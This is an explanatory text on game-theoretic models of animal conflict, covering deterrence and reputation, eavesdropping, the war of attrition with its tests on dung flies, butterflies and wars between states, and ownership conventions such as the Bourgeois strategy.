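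In Berger and De Silva's model, a challenger can give up some payoff to learn about the defender's past before deciding whether to challenge. Earlier models usually provided this information with no loss of payoff. The loss makes deterrence harder to sustain, because challengers have no reason to accept it when all defenders behave alike.

In one of their main simulations, the resource is worth 1, a fight costs each side 1.5 on average after counting the chance of winning, and checking costs 0.1. Suppose that a share *f* of defenders always fight and the others always yield, and that their reputations are accurate. The challengers' average payoffs are:

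- always leave the defender alone: 0
- always take: (1 − *f*) − 1.5*f*
- check, and take only from yielders: (1 − *f*) − 0.1

Checking is the best of the three options when fighters make up between about 7% and 90% of defenders. With fewer fighters, an attacker does better by attacking everyone and accepting an occasional fight. With more, too few defenders yield for checking to be worthwhile.

A defender committed to fighting loses 1.5 whenever an indiscriminate taker arrives, but keeps the resource, worth 1, whenever a challenger first checks whether it will fight. Fighters therefore do better than yielders only if challengers that check outnumber indiscriminate takers by more than three to two.

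No state with successful deterrence is an ESS. If all defenders fight and all challengers check, a challenger who leaves everyone alone without checking saves 0.1 per encounter. If all challengers leave everyone alone, nobody tests the defenders, and yielders can increase by drift, as Doves do among Retaliators, until taking becomes advantageous again. The only ESS is the state in which every challenger takes and every defender yields. In that state, a lone fighter suffers repeated damaging fights, and a challenger who holds back gives up an easy gain.

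Even so, deterrence can develop and last. Berger and De Silva first let challengers check only what a defender did the last time someone tried to take from it. The population is very large, and individuals occasionally switch to whichever strategy is currently best. If there is a good mix of fighters and yielders, checking spreads. Once enough challengers check, fighting becomes the better strategy for defenders, and more of them adopt it. When nearly all defenders fight, challengers do better to leave everyone alone without checking, so checking disappears while deterrence remains.

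Yielders can still accumulate by drift. With the values above, however, checking before taking becomes worthwhile again once yielders exceed 10% of defenders, whereas taking indiscriminately is better than leaving everyone alone only once they exceed 60%. Challengers who check therefore return first, and they push the population back towards deterrence by making fighting the better strategy for defenders. The range of states in which most defenders would fight is stable as a whole, although no exact proportion of fighters is. The Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game has no strategy that checks before attacking, so nothing corrects the drift before Hawks invade.

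The outcome still depends on where the population starts. If nearly everyone takes and yields, deterrence never spreads. It fails from only a small range of starting points when checking reduces fitness much less than fighting does.

Berger and De Silva repeated the analysis with 10,000 simulated agents who made mistakes, sometimes received wrong information and copied the strategy that had made their friends richest. With the costs above, the share of agents who left everyone alone as challengers fluctuated around 70%, and about 20% checked first. A little taking and fighting continued. Defenders' readiness to fight varied widely, probably because attacks were too rare for selection to act on it much. Deterrence failed when the cost of fighting was low.

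### How more information can destroy deterrence

In this model, detailed records of a defender's past behaviour destroy deterrence. A defender can make an attack unprofitable without fighting every time. If it fights in 40% of cases, an attacker gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1.5 with probability 0.4, for an average of zero. A defender that fights slightly more often than that will deter any challenger that knows the figure, and it will have fewer fights than one that never yields.

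Defenders' fighting rates therefore cluster around 40%. Once the rates are nearly identical, telling defenders apart is not worth the effort, so challengers stop checking. Defenders then gain nothing from their reputations, so yielders become more common, followed by challengers who take indiscriminately. In a simulation where challengers could see 35 past responses, the population went through these stages and ended with everyone taking as a challenger and yielding as a defender. As Berger and De Silva increased the number of visible responses, defenders' average payoff fell slowly, then collapsed at a critical number.

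If challengers see only the last response, fighting at random has no such advantage. A defender that yields once is challenged by everyone who checks, until it fights again. Those same challengers leave a defender alone if it fought last time, so its reputation for toughness may last a long time. Selection therefore favours defenders that always fight when challengers know only the last response, but those that fight just often enough to deter challengers when the information is more detailed.

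Berger and De Silva offer this as an explanation of human behaviour, including respect for property where there are no police. Individuals in their model learn by switching and copying strategies, and the results may differ where strategies spread only through offspring. Challengers must also recognise individuals and remember what they did. In the model, easily obtained information about past fights can sustain deterrence, but Berger and De Silva do not test whether this happens in any animal.

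### When bystanders watch who wins

Many animals, from Siamese fighting fish to nightingales, watch the fights of others (Scientific American, *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*). Biologists call this eavesdropping, and Johnstone (2001) added it to the hawk-dove game in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*. Copley (2001) explains in *Spoiling for a fight* that an eavesdropper is more likely to fight an animal it has seen lose. In the simplest version of this rule, the eavesdropper plays Hawk against an opponent that lost its last contest and Dove against one that won.

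Johnstone found that selection favours some eavesdropping whenever an injury costs more than the prize is worth. Take a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4 again, and let eavesdroppers know every opponent's last result at no cost. Hawks, Doves and eavesdroppers earn equal payoffs at the following shares:

| | Without eavesdropping | With eavesdropping |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
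| Eavesdroppers | none | 40% |
| Contests that become fights | 25% | 44% |
| Mean payoff per animal | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Eavesdroppers replace most of the Doves. Hawks win 69% of their contests in this population, so eavesdroppers give way to them 69% of the time. Doves win only 6%, so eavesdroppers nearly always attack them and take the prize. The extra fights happen when an eavesdropper attacks a Hawk that has just lost, or when two eavesdroppers that have both just lost meet and attack each other.

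Watching helps eavesdroppers avoid dangerous opponents. Animals play Hawk 70% of the time, counting attacks by both Hawks and eavesdroppers. If they did so regardless of whom they faced, 49% of contests would become fights, instead of 44%. Johnstone found that fights are rarer than the general level of aggression would suggest, but still more common than without eavesdropping, because eavesdropping raises that level so much.

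Johnstone attributes the increase in aggression to the greater value of victory. The winner gets the prize, and its next opponent is likely to give way if that opponent is an eavesdropper. In the example, Hawks fight in 62.5% of their contests instead of 50%, but selection does not reduce their numbers because their victories help them win later prizes without a fight.

Reputation reduces attacks in Berger and De Silva's game but increases fights in Johnstone's. In the first game, a defender gains a tough reputation by fighting, even if it loses, so a loss does not invite further attacks. Johnstone's eavesdroppers respect only winners, and the loser of a hard fight becomes a target. Any animal in his game can also attack any other, so a reputation for winning is as useful for taking prizes as for defending them.

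Johnstone's result also depends on how closely the contestants are related. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* extends his model to contests between relatives. Eavesdropping usually makes fights more common there too, but in one version of the extended model it can make them less common. If the contestants are closely related, Doves take over the population and fighting stops.

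The animals in Johnstone's model are also equally strong, as in the basic hawk-dove game. A past victory therefore does not predict who would win the next fight, and it matters only because eavesdroppers respond to it. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt let fighting ability vary, so an animal that has won is probably stronger than average. Eavesdroppers cannot see strength directly, but they can infer something about it from the result. In their model, eavesdropping makes aggressive encounters less common.

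## If neither side can be injured, does it pay to refuse ever to give up?

Every strategy so far has depended on the danger of a fight. In many contests, though, neither animal can hurt the other, and each can only keep displaying. The hawk-dove game assumes that a display between two Doves takes no time or energy, but real displays take both, and an animal that stayed longer than its rivals would win every time. Maynard Smith took up this problem in 1974.

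He set aside pushing matches, such as those between male deer, because the larger and stronger male usually wins and an animal can't change its size from one contest to the next. It can, however, vary how long it persists. In a *war of attrition*, the animal that persists longer wins, and both lose the time the contest takes.

Each animal has a limit on how much fitness it will lose by displaying before it leaves. The animal with the higher limit wins the prize, V. Both animals lose only as much fitness as the lower limit, because the contest ends there. An animal with a limit of 30 therefore loses 4 if its rival leaves at 4.

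### Why no single limit lasts

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every animal has a limit of 3, with tiny random differences that decide who wins. Each animal has an even chance of gaining 10 and always loses 3 by competing, so its average gain is 2. A mutant with a limit of 3.1 wins every contest and still loses only 3, because its rivals leave at that point. Its average gain is 7, so it spreads.

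But limits cannot keep rising forever. If every animal has a limit of 8, the average payoff is 5 − 8 = −3, so a mutant that quits at once does better, with a payoff of 0. The same is true of any shared limit above half the value of the prize. If the shared limit is 12, even a mutant that outlasts everyone loses 12 to win a prize worth 10.

In the extreme case, no animal in the population ever gives up. Contests then end only in exhaustion, so a mutant that walks away saves all the time and energy the others waste.

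### A constant chance of quitting

Since no single limit is stable, an ESS must be a mixture of limits that all earn the same average payoff. An animal that keeps displaying for another 0.1 units loses 0.1, but it gains 10 if its opponent leaves in that interval. The expected gain equals the loss if the opponent leaves with a probability of 1 in 100.

In general, the chance of quitting per unit must be 1/V at every moment. If animals quit faster than this, those with longer limits would gain more and become more common, and if they quit more slowly, those with shorter limits would.

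Maynard Smith derived the same result by writing *p*(*x*) for the density of animals with limit *x* and requiring that a limit of *m* earn as much as a slightly higher one. This gives

V *p*(*m*) = 1 − ∫₀ᵐ *p*(*x*) d*x*

The right-hand side is the share of animals whose limit is above *m*. The density of animals that leave at *m* is therefore always 1/V times the share still willing to continue. The solution is an exponential distribution with mean V:

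*p*(*x*) = (1/V) exp(−*x*/V)

The share of animals with a limit above *x* is exp(−*x*/V), which falls by the same proportion with each further unit.

A mutant with any fixed limit *m* does as well against this mixture as the mixture does against itself, so the mixture must also meet the second condition for an ESS. Against an animal with limit *m*, the mixture averages 2V exp(−*m*/V) − V, whereas two animals with limit *m* average V/2 − *m* against each other. The mixture's advantage is

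2V exp(−*m*/V) − 3V/2 + *m*

which is positive for every *m*. With V = 10, it is smallest when *m* is about 6.9, and even there it is 1.9. According to Cannings and Gardiner, in *A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy theory*, Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that a more general version of the game also has a unique ESS.

With a prize of 10, about 37% of animals would persist beyond 10, and 5% would persist beyond 30. Few contests last that long, because either animal can end them. The two animals' chances of quitting add up, so the mean contest lasts 5, half the mean limit. The winner gains 5 on average and the loser loses 5, so the expected net gain is zero. In about 14% of contests, even the winner has a net loss.

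Maynard Smith argued that when two animals compete for food, V is only the energy the loser would use to find another item, not all the energy in the food. If an item contains 100 units of energy and finding another takes 10, the contestants fight over 10. Each uses an average of 5 on the contest, and both can still eat. He was answering the objection that a net gain of zero would mean the animals burn as much energy in the contest as the food contains, which no population could survive.

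### Persisting without commitment

At this ESS, an animal gains nothing by binding itself to a plan. After persisting has reduced its payoff by 8, it faces the same choice as at the start, because it can't recover that loss and its opponent is as likely to leave in the next moment as it was at the start. Staying and leaving have the same expected payoff from then on. Persistence is therefore subgame perfect, unlike a Retaliator's counterattack on a Hawk. An animal doesn't need to choose a limit in advance, since a constant tendency to quit produces the same distribution of limits as the ESS.

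An animal that never gives up wins every contest against this population. Winning uses up 10 on average, its opponents' mean limit, and the prize is worth 10, so its net gain also averages zero. Such animals can increase by drift while they are rare, but they do worse than the rest once they start to meet each other. Even animals that give up at 30 average −25 against each other, while an ordinary member of the population averages about −9 against them.

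A Hawk among Doves does much better than an animal that refuses to give up in the war of attrition. The stubborn animal looks like any other until its rival quits, so the rival has no reason to quit early. As with a commitment to escalate, announcing the refusal is not enough to change the rival's behaviour.

### Unequal values and mistaken roles

So far the prize has been worth the same to both animals. In *The war of attrition with random rewards* (1978), Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith let its value vary from one contestant to another. A hungry animal, for instance, gains more from a meal than a well-fed one. Each contestant knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its opponent.

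An animal's limit then depends on how much it values the prize. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, so that the average is still 10. At the equilibrium, animals with different values do as follows:

| Value of the prize to the animal | Limit | Chance of winning | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 15 | 12.7 | 75% | 5.6 |
| 18 | 28.1 | 90% | 8.1 |

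The animals that value the prize least leave first. When those with a value of 10 are about to leave, the remaining opponents quit at a rate of one in ten per unit. Staying for one more unit is then worth 1.5 to an animal that values the prize at 15, but only 0.5 to one that values it at 5. Each animal leaves when staying stops being worthwhile, so this equilibrium does not need commitment either.

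Contests now last 3.3 on average instead of 5, and the average animal gains 3.3. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) called the zero gain in the original game "rather unsatisfactory" and pointed out that it disappears once contestants differ in this way.

Refusing to give up also becomes a losing strategy even when it is rare. An animal that never quits would spend an average of 10 per contest. If it values the prize at 10, it would gain nothing, whereas it would gain 2.5 by leaving at 3.9. Only animals that value the prize at the maximum, 20, lose nothing by refusing to quit.

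Sometimes the contestants can also see which of them probably has more to gain. Peter Hammerstein and Geoffrey Parker analysed such contests in *The asymmetric war of attrition* (1982), allowing for animals that mistake their roles. Suppose the prize is worth 12 to one animal and 8 to the other, and each gets its own role wrong in one contest in twenty. At the ESS, an animal that believes it has the lower value leaves within about 1 unit, so most contests are short. In slightly under 5% of them, both animals believe they have the higher value, and these contests last about 5 units longer on average.

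These mistakes also rule out the opposite convention, in which the animal with more to gain gives way. Without mistakes, that convention could last, because no animal would stay long enough to discover that its rival would eventually quit. With occasional mistakes, two rivals sometimes each think they have less to gain, so both stay. The prize is worth 10 on average to such animals, so they quit at a rate of one in ten per unit. An animal to which the prize is worth 12 would gain about 1.2 for each unit it stayed against them and lose only 1, so it would do better to stay, and the convention would break down. A visible difference can settle a contest even if it is unrelated to value or strength, as ownership sometimes may.

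### Sixty-nine struggles between dung flies

The original model is difficult to test because the contest ends at the loser's limit, so an observer never sees the winner's. Parker and Thompson (1980) showed in *Dung Fly Struggles* that the lengths of observed contests should still follow an exponential distribution, with a mean half that of the limits. More generally, the average cost of a contest to each animal should be V/2, even if the cost per second rises as the contest goes on.

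They tested this on male dung flies, which wait for females at fresh cattle droppings. A male guards his mate until she has laid her eggs, because the last male to mate with her fertilises about 80% of the eggs she has yet to lay. Other males try to push him off. More than nine in ten attacks end almost immediately, usually within about a second, but if the attacker touches the female, the two males struggle for her.

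Parker and Thompson timed 69 struggles, which lasted 28.2 seconds on average. They converted the energy used in struggling into eggs, based on a searching male fertilising about 0.23 eggs per minute. From studies of flying insects, they estimated that struggling uses between 5 and 100 times as much energy as searching. On these figures, the observed durations imply a prize worth between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs. Their direct estimates of its value, which depended on each male's role and on whether the female was mating or laying, ranged from 3 to 22.5 eggs.

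The 69 durations together also fitted an exponential distribution. This agreement is weak evidence, because a twentyfold uncertainty about the energy used is compatible with almost any plausible value of a female. The agreement also failed when Parker and Thompson divided the data. The male in possession won 52 struggles and the attacker only 17, whereas equal contestants should each win about half. While females were laying, struggles lasted an average of 37.9 seconds when the attacker won and 24.5 seconds when the holder won. In a symmetric war of attrition, the duration should not depend on who wins. The durations of the attackers' wins also did not fit an exponential distribution.

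Parker and Thompson concluded that the struggles are probably not symmetric wars of attrition. The holder has a better position and, once the female is laying, more eggs to lose. They suggested that an attacker that can touch the female holds on to find out how its size compares with the holder's, then leaves or continues accordingly. They still expected some contests between closely matched animals to be wars of attrition.

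### Does a recent meeting with a female make a male persist?

The version with unequal values is easier to test, because an experimenter can try to change what the prize is worth to one contestant. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they wait for females. They have no weapons, and two rivals circle each other in the air until one leaves.

In 2010 Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund staged contests between 60 pairs of male butterflies in large outdoor cages. *Are Territory Disputes Between Male Butterflies Influenced by Motivation?* (Gremban, 2016) describes the procedure. Once a male had won five contests in a row, the researchers counted him as the winner and removed him. Thirty of the losers then spent half an hour with a female, while the other thirty spent it alone. Each loser then took over the sunspot before the researchers brought the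 original winner back.

Losers that had met a female won 53% of the rematches, while those that had been alone won 17%. *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) also reports that rematches took longer to settle when the loser had met a female. Leimar and McNamara consider this qualitatively consistent with the war of attrition with random rewards. A male that has just met a female has reason to value the place more highly, and he stays in the contest longer.

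The experiment shows that recent experience can reverse the result of a contest, but it cannot test the predicted limits because it did not measure how much the males valued the sunspot. Value is probably not the only thing that matters. In the group without females, the original winners won 83% of the rematches, which suggests some lasting difference between the males. Age and body form do not seem to explain it. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that both had little influence in this species, but that more active and exploratory males were more likely to win.

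Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, doubts that these flights are contests of endurance. A war of attrition requires that an animal cannot save energy by stopping its display while its rival continues. Otherwise a male could perch and let the other circle until it tired. Takeuchi and his colleagues found no evidence that displaying puts a rival that does not display at a disadvantage, or that males can reliably tell the sex of a flying butterfly. They argue that each male may be chasing what he takes for a possible mate, and that he leaves when that seems too unlikely.

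Several findings fit this explanation. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave some male black swallowtails female colouring. Flights involving at least one of these males lasted longer than flights between two normal males. Energy reserves also do not consistently predict success. In Takeuchi's review, territory owners had more fat than intruders in one species, less in another, and did not differ significantly from them in four more.

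Mistaken courtship could also explain the cage experiment, if a male that has recently met a female is more likely to expect another. Longer chases after such a meeting therefore do not show that males weigh the value of a territory against the drawbacks of staying. A better test would change the value of the sunspot without changing how likely a male is to mistake his rival for a female.

### Wars between states

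Biologists took the phrase "war of attrition" from human conflict, and Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied a method from animal research to wars. The method distinguishes two ways a loser might decide to stop. If each side fights until it reaches its own limit, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger and, to a lesser extent, when the winner is stronger. If the sides compare their strengths, the loser should give up sooner against a stronger winner.

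Briffa analysed 44 wars between two states, each with a clear winner, from a dataset covering 1823 to 2003. The main measure of strength was an index combining population, military spending, troop numbers, energy use, and iron and steel production. The stronger side was more likely to win. The length of a war increased with the winner's strength and with the loser's strength, and this was also true when Briffa used troop numbers instead of the index.

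These results do not support the idea that losers give up after comparing their military power with the enemy's. They do not match simple attrition either, because duration was related at least as closely to the winner's strength as to the loser's. Briffa suggests that losers fight to the limit of their endurance, while winners sometimes fight longer than they need to, perhaps to punish the loser or force it to accept worse terms.

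The evidence has several limitations. The measures of strength were correlated, so Briffa could not estimate the effects of the winner's and loser's strength together. He used each state's strength when it entered the war, but strength may change a great deal during the fighting. The analysis also leaves out what the states were fighting over. Powerful states may fight for larger stakes or at greater distances, and either could lengthen their wars even if attrition doesn't decide when they stop. Earlier research that Briffa cites found that a state's decision to give up depends partly on the share of the enemy's population under arms, which indicates the enemy's willingness to bear losses more than its power.

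States also damage each other, whereas contestants in Maynard Smith's game lose only the time and energy they spend themselves. Briffa did not compare the lengths of wars with an exponential distribution or estimate what victory was worth. His results are therefore relevant to what information losers use, but they do not test whether a state gains by refusing to give up.

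## Can a rule such as ownership settle contests, and do animals follow it?

Two animals may be equally strong and hungry, yet both can see that one of them reached a resource first. Such a visible difference is a *role asymmetry*, whether or not it affects who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker added one to the hawk-dove game, along with a strategy called *Bourgeois*, which behaves like a Hawk when it owns the resource and like a Dove when it is the intruder.

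Suppose that the prize is worth 4, an injury costs 10, and every animal is the owner in half of its contests. The average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

Two Bourgeois never fight, because the owner escalates and the intruder leaves. Each is the owner half the time, so each averages 2. A Dove among Bourgeois gets nothing as an intruder and wins half of its displays as an owner, so it averages 1. A Hawk takes 4 as an owner, but as an intruder it fights an owner that will not give way and averages −3, so its overall average is 0.5. Both do worse against Bourgeois than Bourgeois does against itself, so Bourgeois is an ESS.

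The old mixture of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves is no longer stable. A rare Bourgeois averages 1.2 against it, the same as everyone else, so selection neither favours nor opposes it. But when Bourgeois animals meet each other, they average 2, while an animal that escalates at random 40% of the time averages 0.8 against them, so Bourgeois takes over. A population of Bourgeois animals scores as high on average as a population of Doves, and Hawks cannot invade it.

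This peace depends on owners being ready to fight. Half the contestants in a Bourgeois population are prepared to escalate, compared with 40% in the mixture. Selection has kept the commitment to escalate but limited it to owners. If a mutant Hawk intrudes, the owner fights for an average payoff of −3, when it could have left with 0. Unlike a Retaliator's threat, this readiness is not lost through drift in the hawk-dove game, because it affects every contest. An owner that only displayed would share its wins with displaying intruders and average 2 instead of 4.

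An intruder obeys the rule only if fighting is worse than leaving. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 3 instead of 10, two Hawks would average 0.5 each, and an intruder would do better to attack than to leave.

Whether Bourgeois persists also depends on how successful strategies spread. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, individuals compare their payoff with their opponent's and copy whoever did better. A Hawk always does better than a Dove it meets, so everyone ends up a Hawk. With the payoffs above, a Hawk also does better than a Bourgeois it meets, by 0.5 to −1.5, so respect for ownership would not stop Hawk from spreading. Under natural selection, Bourgeois can resist Hawk because Bourgeois animals earn 2 from each other, while a Hawk earns only 0.5 against them.

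### Settling a display with an irrelevant label

Maynard Smith proved in 1974 that a rule such as ownership can settle a war of attrition, a contest in which neither side can be injured. He remarked that rational players would toss a coin and the loser would leave at once, and he wanted to know whether selection could produce an equally good way to settle the contest.

Suppose that in each contest one animal sees a label A and the other sees a label B. Each animal sees A as often as B, and the labels don't affect the value of the prize, V, or any animal's ability to persist. Under the rule, the animal that sees A persists up to a limit M, which is greater than V, and the animal that sees B leaves immediately.

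Two animals that follow the rule average V/2 each and waste no time. A mutant that ignores the label and always uses the same limit *m* does worse:

- If *m* is below M, it wins V at no cost when it sees A and loses *m* when it sees B. Its average is V/2 − *m*/2.
- If *m* is above M, it wins V when it sees A, and V − M when it sees B. Its average is V − M/2, which is less than V/2 because M is greater than V.

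If the prize is 10 and M is 12, animals that follow the rule average 5. A mutant with a limit of 3 averages 3.5, and one with a limit of 13 averages 4, so neither can invade. A strategy that ignores the label and picks its limit at random earns a weighted average of such payoffs, so it cannot invade either.

The exponential mixture of limits is the ESS when there are no labels, but it becomes unstable when there are. A rare follower of the rule averages zero against the mixture, as everyone else does. But followers earn V/2 against each other, while the mixture earns only V exp(−M/V) against them. In the example, these payoffs are 5 and 3.

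An animal that sees A must therefore be willing to lose more than the prize is worth, although its opponents leave before it has to. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, call what an animal does when it actually has to fight its "reserve strategy". They point out that the convention is stable only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, yet animals that follow the convention normally never use it. A mutant that would give up after 5 does as well as its neighbours, so such mutants can accumulate by drift, like Doves among Retaliators. If they became common, an intruder could gain by waiting 5 for a prize of 10. Occasional mistakes about roles counteract this drift, because two animals that both think they are the owner test each other's persistence.

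### No random mixtures when roles differ

The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this replacement of a mixture by a rule is general in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a 1978 working paper published in 1980. If the two animals in a contest always have different roles and know which they have, every ESS is pure, meaning that it prescribes one definite action for each role.

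Suppose that intruders escalate at random 30% of the time. This can persist only if escalating and retreating give an intruder the same payoff. Now consider a mutant that always retreats as an intruder but behaves like everyone else as an owner. It does as well against residents as they do against each other, so the residents' strategy is an ESS only if residents do better against mutants than mutants do. But intruders meet only owners, and mutant owners behave like resident owners. The payoffs therefore remain tied, and selection does not remove the mutant.

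The hawk-dove mixture without roles is stable because a mutant that escalates too often eventually meets others that do the same. In a game with roles, however, a strategy that randomises cannot be an ESS, and lecture notes by Geritz (2011) give one proof. An ESS in such a game must be a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any change of action lowers the payoff, but an animal that randomises always has another action that gives the same payoff.

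*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects the result with the economist Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on linked signals and nobody gains by ignoring their own. At traffic lights, for example, a driver who sees red stops because the driver on the other road has green and will go. When roles have no effect on payoffs, the stable ways for animals to use them are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat the players alike and in which ignoring the signal would always make a player worse off.

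### The rule that intruders win

These proofs do not require A to mean "owner". Retreating as an owner and escalating as an intruder, a strategy usually called anti-Bourgeois, is an ESS under the same conditions as Bourgeois. In a population where every animal plays it, they also average a payoff of 2 and never fight.

The two rules cannot coexist for long. When a Bourgeois owner meets an anti-Bourgeois intruder, both escalate and average −3. When the anti-Bourgeois animal is the owner, both display and average 2. Contests between the two types therefore average −0.5, and whichever type is rarer does worse.

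If history alone decided which rule a species follows, we would expect intruders to routinely evict owners in many species. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of two such species, compared with a long list of animals, from sea urchins to mammals, in which the earlier arrival has the advantage. Berger and De Silva note that the basic game cannot explain this imbalance unless owners and intruders differ in some other way.

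An owner and an intruder may differ in how much they have to gain. An owner that knows the territory and has built a nest there loses more by leaving than an intruder does. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that a population that ignored ownership would evolve towards the rule that favours the animal with more to gain, because persisting longer is worthwhile for that animal and not for its opponent. As in the asymmetric war of attrition, the opposite rule could persist only if the population already followed it and no animal mistook its role.

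Owners may also be stronger, since many won their territories in fights. If owners win often enough, they do better by resisting even an intruder that is certain to attack, so anti-Bourgeois cannot last. But ownership is then a sign of strength, and animals that respect it are avoiding fights they would probably lose.

In 1982 Maynard Smith suggested that animals might respect ownership for a reason that does not depend on strength. If owners always gave way, each evicted owner would evict another, and the animals would have no time left to breed. Kokko and colleagues built a model to find out whether this reason is enough.

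### When fighting changes the number of rivals

In Kokko and colleagues' model, territory owners breed, and "floaters" without territories do not. A floater can challenge an owner or wait until one dies. If both animals fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser may be killed. Kokko and colleagues calculated what a territory is worth from how long an owner can expect to keep it, and how much losing it matters from how soon a floater can expect to find another, instead of using fixed values of V and C.

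The more often other floaters fight, the better it is for a floater to wait for an empty territory. Suppose that owners and floaters each die from causes other than fighting at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, that a floater visits ten occupied territories in that time, and that half of all losers die. If floaters never challenge owners, the model's equations give one floater for every territory. If they always challenge, so many die that there is only one floater for every eleven territories, and each finds territories left empty by natural deaths eleven times as often.

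Fighting has the opposite effect on owners. When fights kill off floaters, fewer challengers arrive, so a territory is likely to stay in the same hands for longer and is more worth defending. The model has four possible stable outcomes:

| Outcome | Owners | Floaters | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete respect | Always defend | Never challenge | Owners often die from other causes; fights are dangerous |
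| Partial respect | Always defend | Sometimes challenge | Fights are dangerous enough to deter some challenges |
| No respect | Always defend | Always challenge | Floaters die young and rarely find territories; owners live long; fights are fairly safe |
| Intruders win | Always leave | Always challenge | Owners die often; floaters live long and visit many territories; fights are dangerous |

A population in which neither owners nor floaters are ever prepared to fight is never stable. Partial respect, in which floaters challenge at random, is consistent with Selten's theorem because the theorem applies to games in which an animal's payoff depends only on its opponent. Here floaters also affect each other through the number of vacancies, so a floater that challenges too often suffers when others do the same.

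Maynard Smith's argument about endless evictions does not exclude the intruder-wins rule, which is stable in the model wherever complete respect for ownership is stable. But a population is less likely to reach that rule. Kokko and colleagues started populations with no respect for ownership and tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, danger and mobility. Complete or partial respect evolved in 592 cases, animals kept fighting over every contested territory in 398, and the intruder-wins rule evolved in only 10. In those 10 cases, owners died from causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the floaters' rate, which is hard to imagine in nature.

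These figures do not predict outcomes in real species, because the random combinations do not reflect how common such conditions are. They also depend on the starting point, which Kokko and colleagues defend by arguing that territorial behaviour probably began before animals had any rule about ownership. If so, the model explains why anti-Bourgeois is rare without assuming that owners are stronger or value their territories more.

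Respect for ownership evolved even without differences in strength, and adding them reinforced it surprisingly little. In one example, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23% when half were born strong and always beat weaker opponents. In the second case, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters.

### Owners that attack and intruders that remember

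An owner may also need to protect a resource it can lose gradually, such as the food on its territory. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, asked when selection favours defending such a resource. If intruders treat all owners alike, an owner should attack only if the food this saves increases its fitness more than the fight reduces it.

If intruders can learn which owners attack, an owner can do better by always attacking thieves, even though no single attack is worthwhile. Suppose that an owner loses 2 in a theft and another 1 if it attacks the thief, and that the thief keeps everything it took. A peaceful owner that suffers a theft on 80% of occasions loses 1.6 on average. An owner that always attacks loses 3 per theft, but if intruders have learned to avoid it and steal from it on only 20% of occasions, it loses 0.6 on average.

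Intruders benefit from remembering owners only if owners differ. Hinsch and Komdeur argue that owners always differ somewhat, because of mutation, age, condition or upbringing. A little variation favours cautious intruders, caution makes aggressive owners more successful, and the two traits then increase together. In the deterrence game of Berger and De Silva, detailed information could make defenders so alike that checking their past was no longer worthwhile, but a steady supply of variation guards against this.

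They tested the argument in a simulation with 500 owners and 500 floaters. Each floater could visit 20 territories and kept a record of how often each owner had attacked it. The population started out peaceful and incautious. When floaters could not adjust to individual owners, they went on stealing, and defence evolved only if fights reduced fitness very little. When floaters could adjust, owners came to attack and thefts became rare, even if fights greatly reduced fitness and even if attacks did not reduce the amount stolen.

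The feedback failed when fighting harmed owners much more than intruders and remembering owners also carried a penalty. It returned when 10% of the animals were "tough" and suffered only a fifth of the usual harm from fighting as owners, because their attacks gave floaters a reason to tell owners apart. Letting a floater compare two territories before deciding had a similar effect.

Selection can also favour commitment to escalate in this way. An owner loses more than it gains from an attack, but the habit is favoured because intruders later stay away. The model cannot explain why owners win and intruders lose contests over whole territories. Owners in the simulation keep their territories for life, so a rule that intruders win could never have evolved. Hinsch and Komdeur restrict their argument to resources that animals can share and describe the model as a proof of principle.

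### Baboons, butterflies and spiders

Maynard Smith's main example of a pure convention came from Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons, whose males may fight over a female. Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male entered the enclosure, he avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles, using another female, and again the male that had arrived first kept her.

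A lasting difference in strength would have favoured the same male both times, so it does not explain the reversal. A difference in motivation might. A quarter of an hour was enough for the pair to form a bond, so the first male may have valued the female more, and she may have preferred him. The experiment is good evidence that baboons can settle such conflicts by who came first, but weaker evidence that being first had no other effect.

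Maynard Smith also mentioned young jumping spiders, which defend the space around wherever they are. The spider that sees the other first turns and advances, and the other retreats. He called this a trivial contest. Neither spider has much reason to break the rule, because each is defending only the spot it is standing on.

The most famous test involved speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight. In 1978 Nick Davies netted owners, waited until another male had settled in the patch, and then released them. The new occupant won every time after a brief flight, as expected if males follow the Bourgeois strategy.

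Later work contradicted this. Leimar and McNamara recount field observations in which an owner left its sunspot for a while and another male moved in. The original owner typically came back and retook the sunspot after an aerial contest. In 2004 Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund found evidence that males with a more aggressive disposition accumulate as residents, which would explain why residents usually win. The cage experiment with females, which changed how long males persisted, also suggests that ownership alone does not decide the result.

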